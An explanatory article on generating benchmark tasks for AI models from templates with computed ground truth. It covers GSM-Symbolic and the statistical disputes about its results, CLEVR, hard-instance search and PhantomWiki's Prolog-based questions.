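# Generating evaluation tasks for AI assistants from templates, with automatically computed ground truth

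## How a task generator works

A benchmark for AI assistants is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring what an assistant does on each one. People can write each task and work out its answer by hand. In template-based generation, a designer writes a task with blanks, and a program fills the blanks many times and computes the correct answer for each version. A few hundred templates can yield thousands of tasks this way, from arithmetic problems to errands in the apps of a simulated phone.

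### The parts

A *task template* is a task with blanks, such as "How much rain fell in {city} on {date}?" A *parameter* is a value that fills a blank. Filling every blank produces an *instance*, a concrete task that an assistant can attempt. The *generator* is the program that chooses the parameters and produces the instances. A *seed* is a number that fixes the generator's random choices, so anyone with the same code, data and seed gets the same instance. The parameters may come from a list that the designer typed in, or the generator may create them or take them from the records of an existing dataset, a method called *dataset sampling*.

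The *ground truth* is the standard for scoring a response. It can be a *reference answer*, which is a stored correct answer, or a set of conditions for a *checker* to test. A checker is a program that decides whether a response is correct. Some tasks also need apps, files or databases for the assistant to use, such as a calendar for booking a meeting. Their contents before the assistant acts are the *initial state*, and their contents afterward are the *end state*. For a booking task, the checker reads the end state and can ignore the assistant's written reply.

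Put together, a generator is a function, and one of its outputs is another function:

```
generator(template, seed, data)  →  prompt, initial state, checker
checker(response, end state)     →  pass or fail
```

The prompt is the text the assistant receives. For a plain question, the initial state contains at most the data to consult, and the checker only compares the response with a reference answer.

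*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates training problems for language models, uses almost the same scheme. Each environment consists of an input template, a problem generator and a verifier (*RLVE*'s term for a checker). The generator receives a difficulty level and draws parameters that fill the template and determine the verifier for that problem. Because the question and the check come from the same parameters, nobody has to solve the problem afterwards to find the right answer.

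### Three questions about rainfall

Suppose the data are a week of daily rainfall in three cities, in millimeters (the figures are invented).

| City | 1 June | 2 June | 3 June | 4 June | 5 June | 6 June | 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 12 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Lisbon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mumbai | 0 | 5 | 31 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

For "How much rain fell in {city} on {date}?" the generator *retrieves* the ground truth from the table. With one seed, it draws Bergen and 4 June, reads the cell and stores 15 mm. The template has 21 instances, one per cell, and each reference answer is as reliable as the table. The comparison has to accept "15", "15 mm" and "1.5 cm", since all three are correct. Eleven of the 21 cells hold a zero, so an assistant that always replies "0 mm" without looking at the table scores 52%. A designer can lower that score by making the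 generator draw dry days less often.

The generator has to compute the answer to "Which city had the wettest week?" because no single cell contains it. A short program adds up each row, gets 44, 2 and 49, and returns Mumbai. This template has no blank in its wording, so new instances come from putting in another week's data. The program treats "wettest" as having the most total rainfall, but Bergen had the most rainy days, five to four. An assistant that counted days would answer Bergen, which is defensible, and be marked wrong. Rewording the template to ask for "the most rain in total" fixes this. The generator must also throw out any week in which two cities tie for first place. A mistake in the program is worse than a mistake in one cell because it can corrupt the reference answers of every instance.

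"Pick a dry day for a picnic in {city}" has several right answers, so the generator *delegates* the decision to a checker. In Bergen, both 2 June and 6 June were dry. If the stored ground truth were "2 June", an assistant that picked 6 June would wrongly fail. A checker instead finds the date in the response, confirms that the table covers it, looks up the rainfall and passes the response if the figure is zero. The generator should first check that the city had a dry day. It should probably also avoid Lisbon, where a random date passes six times out of seven. If the task were to put the picnic in a calendar, the initial state would include a calendar without a picnic, and the checker would look there for a new event on a dry day.

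Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one, and task designers can take advantage of this. To make a Sudoku puzzle, Zeng and colleagues start from a random completed grid and blank out some cells. Their verifier tests a response against the rules for rows, columns and subgrids, so it accepts any valid solution, and they don't need to write a program that solves Sudoku. They also build calculus problems backwards from the answer. The generator picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result, and the verifier compares the response with the original function.

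### Why designers generate tasks

The plainest reason to generate problems rather than collect them is cost. Zeng and colleagues note that DeepMath-103K, a collected set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of graphics-processor time to build. That is about $1.34 a problem before counting the processor time. An extra instance from a finished template costs close to nothing, but the template itself takes work to write. Zeng and colleagues engineered all 400 of their environments by hand, after trying to have language models do it. The models had trouble keeping the templates unambiguous, making the generators produce valid and varied problems, and writing verifiers that could handle the different ways a model might phrase its output.

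Generation also supplies fresh instances, which help against *contamination*, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Psychological tests have long had a similar problem, because people memorize questions and pass them on. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews evidence that people who retake an identical test improve by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for people who take an alternate version. But when the alternate questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. The comparison with language models is loose, but it suggests that new cities and dates would defeat a model that had memorized the old answers and would do much less against one that had practiced on the template. The survey *Recent Advances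 in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) similarly warns that models may train on tasks of the same kind once designers publish rule-generated data.

A generator can also take difficulty as an input. A fixed benchmark has a fixed level of complexity, as *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) points out, and it becomes too easy as models improve. With a generator, the difficulty can be raised. The wettest-week question, for example, is harder with 300 cities than with three. Zeng and colleagues follow a useful rule that a model able to solve problems at one level should also be able to solve those at lower levels. A model that can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten, because it could add a number smaller than the rest and sort all eleven.

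Designers can be wrong about which parameters matter, though. For *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items*, Meisner, Luecht and Reckase (1993) wrote 16 generators for the mathematics section of the ACT, an American college-admission test. They restricted the random numbers so that questions from the same generator would need nearly identical skills, then drew eight questions from each generator and gave every question to about 426 students. For six of the generators, the share of correct answers still varied more between questions than chance would allow. In one of the six, students had to find the sum of the two solutions of a quadratic equation. About 46% got it right when the coefficient of x was 1, and about 56% did when it was 2, 3 or 4. The researchers planned a follow-up to see whether that difference would persist.

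### From school tests to simulated worlds

The method began in educational testing as *automatic item generation* (an item is a test question). In 1962 Ebel complained that test construction seemed to have "more in common with artistic creation than with scientific measurement". The next year Wells Hively developed the "item form", which Osburn later defined as a fixed sentence structure with variable elements and a stated set of replacements for each. Meisner and colleagues, who recount this history, give the example of a linear equation with three blanks. If each blank can hold any whole number from 2 to 20, the form defines 19³ = 6,859 items. When Hively's group tested item forms in 1968, whole tests built from the same forms gave equivalent total scores, but results on items from a single form varied enough that the group had "only moderate faith" in a form as one uniform kind of task.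 Sommer and Arendasy date the field's roots to the 1970s. Testing bodies now use such templates in admission tests and in Canada's medical licensing exam. In most of the studies Sommer and Arendasy cite, developers had to discard 10 to 30% of the generated items after trying them out on people.

AI researchers took up the approach with simulated worlds. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), from a group at Facebook, introduced bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks generated from something like a text adventure game. The simulation runs commands such as "joe get football", and a simple grammar turns them into English. If a question asks where the football is, the generator takes the answer from the state of the simulated world. Weston and colleagues compared the tasks to software tests, each for one skill, and cautioned that they used a vocabulary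 of only 150 words and were no substitute for real data. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to pictures. Its program scattered three to ten colored shapes in a scene, rendered the image and kept the list of objects. Each template paired a sentence, such as "How many {color} {material} things are there?", with a small program that filtered the list and counted what was left. The generator skipped questions with a needless clue and questions with no single answer, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes stood there. It also balanced the answers so that guessing the most common one would gain little. It produced 999,968 questions about 100,000 images from 90 families of templates.

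### Many instances, few templates

With a hundred cities and a thousand days of data, the question about rain on a given date has 100,000 instances, all of which require the assistant to look up a cell in a table. An assistant that misreads the date format will fail nearly all of them, so the margin of error on its score depends on the number of templates as well as the number of instances. Some early image-question datasets had few distinct questions. Johnson and colleagues found only 244 unique questions among the 15,616 in a dataset called SHAPES, and another, DAQUAR, had 420 synthetic questions from eight templates.

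CLEVR looked much better. More than 853,000 of its questions were unique, and only about one in eight test questions also appeared in the training set. Models trained on it reached 97 to 99% accuracy. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) then introduced seven new templates built from familiar parts. CLEVR has phrases like "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never uses such a phrase in such a question. The new templates made this and similar combinations, while the pictures stayed the same. FiLM, a model with a reported 97.7% on CLEVR, got 66% on the simplest of the new comparison questions and 34% on counting questions that joined two descriptions with "or". NS-VQA, which translates each question into a program, had a reported 99.8% on CLEVR. It stayed above 95% on four of the new templates but fell to 33% on the worst.

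These small models were trained only on CLEVR, and their weakness could be partly fixed. As few as 36 training examples from each new template improved all three models that Bahdanau and colleagues retrained. A later design, in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020), beat comparable models on CLOSURE by almost 24 points. The problem matters to benchmark builders because CLEVR's own test set, with nearly 150,000 questions, had not revealed it.

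Training experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest the same thing. They trained four models identically, except that the models had 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that the models had never seen. Accuracy rose with each larger collection, even though a single environment can produce unlimited problems. This result is about what models learn, so it applies to testing only by analogy. The limit is more direct in human testing, where Sommer and Arendasy report that practical item generators have had between 6 and about 60 templates. They also report that the number of templates caps how many items of distinct difficulty a generator can offer, however many items it produces. If one template leaks, every item from it is compromised.

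## GSM-Symbolic: word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of nearly 8,800 word problems for schoolchildren, all solvable with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Karl Cobbe and colleagues released it in 2021, and it became one of the standard tests of language models. Because the questions and answers are public, a high score may partly reflect contamination. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the test set into templates and generated 50 instances of each, 5,000 questions in all. They concluded from the results that language models do not really reason. Other researchers have disputed whether the scores support that conclusion, partly because of how the generator chose its numbers.

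### From a question to a template

In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube (14). Mirzadeh and colleagues show the template they made from it, shortened here:

```
{name} gets out toys for her {family}: {x} blocks, {y} stuffed
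animals and {z} rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total
to {total}. How many balls were in the tube?
```

name        any name from a list
family      nephew, cousin or brother
x, y, z     5 to 100 each
total       100 to 500
ans         85 to 200
condition   x + y + z + ans = total
```

The worked solution has the same blanks as the question, so the values that fill the question also fill the calculation and give the reference answer. The condition keeps the question and solution consistent. In other templates, it is often a divisibility rule that ensures a whole-number answer. Here, a generator can draw four of the numbers and add them to get the total. Drawing all five independently and discarding the draws that break the condition would give the same mix of questions, but it would discard nearly every draw, since only one of about 400 possible totals fits any choice of the other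 four numbers.

One instance from each template makes a set of 100 questions corresponding to the original 100. With 50 instances per template, there are 50 versions of the test, so each model gets 50 scores instead of one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the templates in four ways:

- A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template's text, which would have meant that the annotator had missed a blank.
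- A program confirmed that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer.
- People read ten random instances of each template, or 1,000 questions.
- After all the models had taken the test, a program flagged every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, and people reviewed those again.

The last check is an easy way to find wrong reference answers, though it misses any mistake that two models share. The second check misses a problem in the Sophie template, which cannot produce the question it came from, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov noted in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). The original values meet the condition (31 + 8 + 9 + 14 = 62), but 62 is below the smallest total the template allows, and 14 is far below the smallest possible answer.

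### What conditions do to the numbers

Conditions on a template can change the mix of numbers in its problems. In an invented example, *m* friends share *n* boxes of *k* pens equally, and the question is how many pens each friend gets. If *n* runs from 2 to 5, *k* from 6 to 9 and *m* from 2 to 4, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, but only 30 give a whole number.

| Friends (*m*) | Combinations | Whole-number answers | Share before discarding | Share after |
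|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 33% | 27% |

If a generator draws values at random and discards invalid combinations, two friends will appear 1.5 times as often as four. If dividing by 4 is harder than dividing by 2, the condition unintentionally makes the test easier. The distribution of box sizes shifts even more. Boxes of six appear in 10 of the 30 valid combinations, boxes of seven appear in only 4, and five boxes of seven never appear. The designer can restore the balance for *m* by drawing *m* first and then choosing among the pairs of *n* and *k* that are valid with it. Boxes of seven would still be rare, at 13% of instances instead of 25%, so it is worth deciding which parameter matters most and tabulating the distributions of the others.

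Conditions also reduce the number of instances a template can produce. This template has 30 valid sets of numbers, so it cannot supply 50 different ones until the designer widens a range. Ranges for small whole numbers can mostly be widened only upward. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to stay close to the original numbers, because they meant to test reasoning and not arithmetic, but they had to widen the ranges somewhat to get enough valid instances from each template.

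### The 2024 results

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Most were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI. The researchers put eight worked examples before every question and told the models to reason step by step. The table gives some of the models' scores, in percent.

| Model | 100 original questions | 50 generated sets: mean (standard deviation) | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
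|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 (3.6) | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 (2.9) | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 (3.0) | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88 | 82.1 (3.4) | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 (1.9) | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 (1.8) | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores varied from one generated set to the next, although every set required the same reasoning. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the generated questions than on the originals. The researchers reported that for 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the distribution of scores on the generated sets, and they suggested contamination as one explanation.

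GSM-Symbolic tested the two changes separately, using some sets with new names and the old numbers, and others with new numbers and the old names. When only the names changed, scores still varied between sets, but the score on the original problems was near the middle of the range. Changing only the numbers lowered the average score and widened the spread, and changing both names and numbers increased both effects.

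GSM-Symbolic also varies the length of the questions. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, for a total of $31. A harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes ($24), and the hardest adds a 25% discount on bills above $10 ($18). Accuracy fell with each added clause for nearly every model. The clearest exception was o1-preview, which did about as well on the hardest version as on the basic one.

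The most widely discussed test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 18% on this test, and even o1-preview's dropped by almost 19 percentage points. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting clause mostly did not help, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

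Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models' reasoning was fragile and perhaps "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". They proposed that models imitate solution steps from their training data, which would explain why new numbers, longer questions and unfamiliar clauses all lowered scores.

### Testing the fall for significance

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores also vary by chance. If a model gets each question right independently with probability *p*, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is 4.1 points for *p* = 0.79. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of only 3.0. Ivanova and colleagues made this comparison across the models and found that the spread was no larger than chance would produce. It was somewhat smaller, probably because templates differ in difficulty, and a template that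 a model always or never solves adds nothing to the spread. A gap of 13 or 14 points between the best and worst scores is also normal for 50 draws with a standard deviation of 3. The spread grows on longer questions for a similar reason, since *p*(1 − *p*) increases as accuracy falls toward one half.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the fall from the original scores with a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact and checks whether the average of the 50 sets differs from it. Gemma2-9b-it fell by 7.9 points. The average of its 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so on this test the fall is almost 19 standard errors and highly significant. But the original score comes from just 100 questions. Counting its uncertainty too, the same fall is about 1.9 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. Using a test that allows for both sources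 of uncertainty, Ivanova and colleagues found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the generated questions and one did significantly better. The drop from irrelevant clauses was significant for every model.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues responded that they view reasoning differently from their critics. They hold that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so an ideal reasoner's chance of success on a given question is either 1 or 0. They are interested in how often a model that solved the original question also solves the renamed version. Gemma2-9b did not always do so, as an ideal reasoner would. They did not think extensive significance testing would add much to their main point. They accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and left readers to choose between the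 two sets of assumptions.

Their argument is reasonable when applied to the spread in scores. A model that solves a problem about Sophie and fails the same problem about Claire is unreliable, even if its scores vary no more than chance predicts. But the argument doesn't extend to the fall in average score. An inconsistent model would fail some renamed questions it had solved before and solve others it had failed, so its average could stay the same.

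### A rerun with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again on the 100 original questions and their 5,000 variants. They analyzed the answers with a mixed model, which combines an effect common to all the questions with a separate adjustment for each template. For each language model, they estimated:

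```
log-odds(correct) = a + b × variant + u[template]
```

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a generated one, so *b* measures the fall from original to generated questions. The last term, a random effect, gives each template its own baseline difficulty, and these baselines are assumed to follow a normal distribution. Without the random effect, 50 versions of the Sophie question would count as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

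To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, Długosz and colleagues fitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They kept all of a template's questions together. This is a simple method related to the hierarchical bootstrap discussed under DigiWorld. They counted the change as significant if nearly all the estimates of *b* fell on the same side of zero.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the change was significant for only eight. Phi-2 had by far the largest drop, from 60% to 39.7%. Its odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times its odds of solving the original. Most of the others lost between one and nine points, and drops of that size are hard to confirm because each template has only one original question. The 5,000 variants give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy on variants, but its accuracy on the originals is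 estimated from only 100 right-or-wrong answers. Adding templates would therefore help much more than generating another 5,000 variants.

Testing 20 models also makes a false positive more likely. After a standard correction for this, only phi-2's change remained significant. But if no model had really changed, 20 tests should produce about one false positive, and eight significant results is well above that, although the tests weren't independent because the models took the same questions and many are closely related. It seems likely that several of these models really were somewhat worse on the generated questions, and that 100 original questions are too few to tell which ones.

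The rerun also raises doubts about some of the 2024 scores. Gemma-7b's score originally fell by 24.4 points, but in the rerun it fell by only 0.3. Llama3-8b's originally rose by 13.6 points, but in the rerun it fell by 7.6. These were two of the four models with a significant change in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis. Długosz and colleagues suggest that model versions or small details of the prompts had changed. Another possible explanation is that the 2024 results table lists some results under the wrong model. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the generated questions, and does the same for the two Llama3-8b models, which would be very unlikely if each model had been run separately.

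### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues then compared the whole numbers in the two groups of questions and found that those in the generated questions tended to be larger. At the size where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the generated questions, far more than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

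To measure the effect on accuracy, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load rises by 1 when any number gets ten times larger. Sophie's question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a load of 5.1. One of its variants, about a woman called Valeria, has 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a load of 7.4. They added the load to the mixed model as a second effect. For phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76, so going from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would cut the odds almost in half.

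On the original prompt, larger numbers were associated with significantly lower accuracy for four of the eight models. When the analysis controlled for number load, the fall in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight, though it had not always shrunk much. The odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49 for gemma-2b, but from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-2's fall remained significant, with an odds ratio of 0.31.

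The researchers also had the eight models write a short Python function for each problem and let the computer do the arithmetic. The number effect was no longer significant for any model. Phi-2's 20-point fall shrank to 2.2 points with one version of this prompt (66.0% on the originals, 63.8% on the variants), and with the other version it did slightly better on the variants. This suggests that arithmetic was the cause, but not conclusively, because phi-2 had also left many answers blank only under the original prompt.

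On Valeria's question, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got a negative number and answered that the problem contained an error. The correct answer is 90. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic failures should not count as failures of reasoning, but only the first mistake in this response is arithmetic.

Arithmetic errors probably can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the generated ones. At those rates, the model would get all the calculations in a four-calculation problem right about 95.7% and 93.4% of the time. That is a difference of roughly two points, while the model's accuracy fell by eight. Models that are worse at arithmetic would lose more. Ivanova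 and colleagues estimated that the wide number ranges in the Sophie template lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that template by 4.5 points compared with more realistic ranges, and Llama3-8b's by less than one.

### Irrelevant clauses on newer models

*GSM-Symbolic*'s irrelevant-clause test gave the clearest result in 2024, but a later rerun suggests that many such clauses were relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 1,000 generated questions, of which 945 were usable. The models' scores dropped about as much as in 2024.

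GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the player's total. On the 117 remaining questions, the drop was between zero and two points, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero for any of the three models. One of those models was GPT-4o, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation.

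The filter may also have removed clauses that were fair but difficult. A language model is likely to call a clause irrelevant when it is easy for language models to ignore, and the auditors differed: GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while a second auditor kept 36%. The clause about Oliver's small kiwis still seems irrelevant to most readers. But the generator relied on the assumption that adding a clause would leave the reference answer unchanged, which was doubtful for many clauses.

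### Choosing the hardest instances

All these tests used randomly drawn parameters. A model that fails one instance in fifty will look reliable on a random sample, even if its failures are concentrated in particular kinds of numbers. In *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) instead searched for hard instances, changing only the parameters and keeping the solution steps the same.

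They first defined a measure of difficulty. For each template, they collected 200 correct responses from the model under test and recorded its internal activations while it wrote them. The difficulty of a new instance is the distance between its response's activations and that group, adjusted for how much the group varies (the Mahalanobis distance). Given one right and one wrong answer from Llama-3.1-8B, the measure ranked the wrong one as more difficult 80% of the time. The model's own confidence did little better than chance.

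The search starts from one instance and changes one parameter at a time, keeping only versions that meet the template's conditions. A quick estimate based on the question alone narrows the candidates. In each of 15 rounds, the model answers up to 256 of the remaining candidates, and the search carries the 16 most difficult instances found so far into the next round. On the typical template, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the instances the search kept fell to zero by the sixth round.

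Mondorf and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell from the original questions, both on all the instances the search had tried and on an equal number of random instances. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 9.0 points under the search and 2.2 under random sampling, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 17.6 and 9.7. Llama-3.1-70B lost the least under the search, 2.3 points. When the researchers sorted the instances into 20 bands of difficulty, that model's accuracy stayed above 80% through the 16th band but was only 42% in the hardest, where Llama-3.1-8B got 11% right.

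These models came out in the second half of 2024, so they are newer than most of those in *GSM-Symbolic* but far behind the best models of late 2026. The band results also need careful interpretation because the difficulty score depends on the model's response. Wrong responses tend to look unusual, so the hardest bands contain more wrong answers partly because of how the score is defined. The search shows that a template contains instances that a model fails, but it does not estimate how often a user would meet them. It would also tend to find any instances with faulty wording or reference answers, so people should read the hardest ones before attributing the failures to the model.

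The hard instances were useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, divided them into three levels of difficulty and trained a copy of the model on each. They tested the copies on templates not used in training. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after training on the easiest third, and to 83% after training on the hardest.

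## PhantomWiki: questions about an invented world, answered by a logic program

A word problem can be reused with new names and numbers because its text contains everything needed to solve it. Questions about real people are harder to reuse. A model that gives Mozart's date of birth may have remembered it rather than looked it up, and changing the date in his article could contradict other articles. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues point out in *PhantomWiki* (2025) that a Mozart born in 2025 could not have met Beethoven in 1787, so Beethoven's article would need editing too. Their generator instead invents a world of people, writes an encyclopedia article about each one and asks questions that a model can answer only from the articles.

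### Inventing the people

The generator builds family trees first. It repeatedly picks a person and adds a parent or child, within limits on the depth of the tree and the number of children, until the world is as large as the user wants. It then makes each pair of people friends with the same probability. Surnames follow the family tree, and birth dates fit the family relations. Each person also gets one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.

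PhantomWiki assigns friendships without regard to age or family. In a sample world, Alvaro Smock, born in the year 867, is friends with his own son and with a man 91 years younger. This is strange but probably makes the test better, because common sense doesn't help in guessing who is friends with whom.

Fixed sentence templates turn the facts into articles, with lines such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." An article lists a person's parents, siblings, children, spouse and friends, but not nephews or cousins, so a reader has to work those out from several articles.

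Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the articles, but found factual errors. If an article named the wrong sibling, a model that read it carefully could be marked wrong. Finding such errors would mean checking every article, so the researchers kept the stiff but reliable templates.

### Writing a question and its query together

The questions come from a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or other symbols. "Context-free" means that the choice of replacement doesn't depend on the surrounding words. PhantomWiki's grammar is short enough to show here in slightly different notation:

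```
QUESTION → Who is PERSON?
         | What is the {attribute} of PERSON?
         | How many {relations} does ANYONE have?
PERSON   → the {relation} of ANYONE
         | the person whose {attribute} is {value}
ANYONE   → PERSON | {name}
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives. PERSON can contain ANYONE, which can turn into another PERSON, so a question can grow to any length. Choosing "the {relation} of" twice and then "the person whose" produces this task template:

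```
Who is the {relation} of the {relation} of the person
whose {attribute} is {value}?
```

With the right parameters it becomes "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"

As the grammar builds the question, it also builds a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog program consists of facts, such as `hobby("David", "birdwatching")`, and rules for deriving more facts. PhantomWiki's rule for nephews is:

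```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).
```

Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and Y is a son of A. A query is a pattern with unknowns, and Prolog searches for every way to fill them in.

Here is a simplified, invented world of seven people:

| Person | Hobby | Friends | Sibling | Sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | birdwatching | Clara, Nora | none | none |
| Nora | birdwatching | David, Tom | none | none |
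| Clara | chess | David | Tom | Max |
| Tom | baking | Nora | Clara | Leo, Sam |
| Leo | sailing | none | Sam | none |
| Sam | pottery | none | Leo | none |
| Max | juggling | none | none | none |

The birdwatching question becomes the query below, followed by the search. (PhantomWiki puts the three conditions in the opposite order, which gives the same answers.)

```
?- hobby(X1, "birdwatching"), friend(X1, X2), nephew(X2, Y).

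X1 = David   X2 = Clara   A = Tom      Y = Leo, Sam
             X2 = Nora    no sibling
X1 = Nora    X2 = David   no sibling
             X2 = Tom     A = Clara    Y = Max
```

The full set of answers is Leo, Sam and Max. A model that stopped after finding the first birdwatcher would miss Max.

Prolog can find every answer because the program contains every fact about the world. Anything that doesn't follow from its facts and rules is false, whereas a database of real people might omit a nephew because nobody had recorded him. The grammar also saves work, since one set of rules answers questions of any length, while ToolQA needed a hand-written answer program for each template. But an error in the rule for nephews would affect every question that used the word.

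### Scoring a list of names

The questions say "the nephew" even when there are several, so the prompt tells the model to list all the correct answers. The score for each list is its F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the listed names that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct names that are listed:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The response "Leo, Sam" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. Listing all seven people gives a precision of 3/7 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.6. That is a high score for a response that required no reasoning, but listing everyone scores well only in tiny worlds. With three correct answers among 50 people, it would score 0.11.

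F1 gives credit for partial answers, which makes averages harder to interpret. An average of 50% could mean that a model answered half the questions perfectly, or that it found part of the answer to nearly all of them.

### Longer questions and larger worlds

Gong and colleagues measure a question's difficulty in reasoning steps. Each link in the chain adds at least one step, and relations that the articles don't state add more. *Nephew* takes two steps and *second cousin* takes five.

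To test reasoning, PhantomWiki keeps the world at 50 people and varies the length of the questions. The articles for a world this size total about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which easily fit in a prompt. To test retrieval, it limits questions to ten steps and enlarges the world until the articles no longer fit and the model has to search for the ones it needs.

The two tests aren't completely separate. With about 600 hobbies, a birdwatcher in a world of 50 people will usually be the only one, but in a world of 5,000 each hobby belongs to about eight people. A question about "the person whose hobby is birdwatching" in the larger world has about eight starting points instead of one, so it requires more reasoning as well as more searching. Questions that start from a name avoid this problem because names in the experiments were unique.

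### The 2025 results

For the experiments, Gong and colleagues ran the grammar to a depth of 20, which gives 50 templates with chains of up to eight relations. They drew ten questions from each template, or 500 per world, and used three seeds to make three worlds of each size. The templates vary in only three ways: their opening words ("Who is" in 17, "What is" in 16 and "How many" in 17), the length of the chain, and whether the chain ends with a name or an attribute.

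The researchers tested four models. In one setup, the prompt contained all the articles and some worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In another, the model could fetch articles by title or search them for a phrase, for up to 50 steps. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

| Model | All articles, 50 people | All articles, 500 people | Search, 50 people | Search, 500 people | Search, 5,000 people |
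|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Every model scored lower when the prompt contained ten times as many articles. Scores with search fell much less as the world grew, though DeepSeek-R1-32B did badly throughout, which Gong and colleagues attribute to its poor use of tools. All the models did well on the shortest questions and worse as the number of steps increased.

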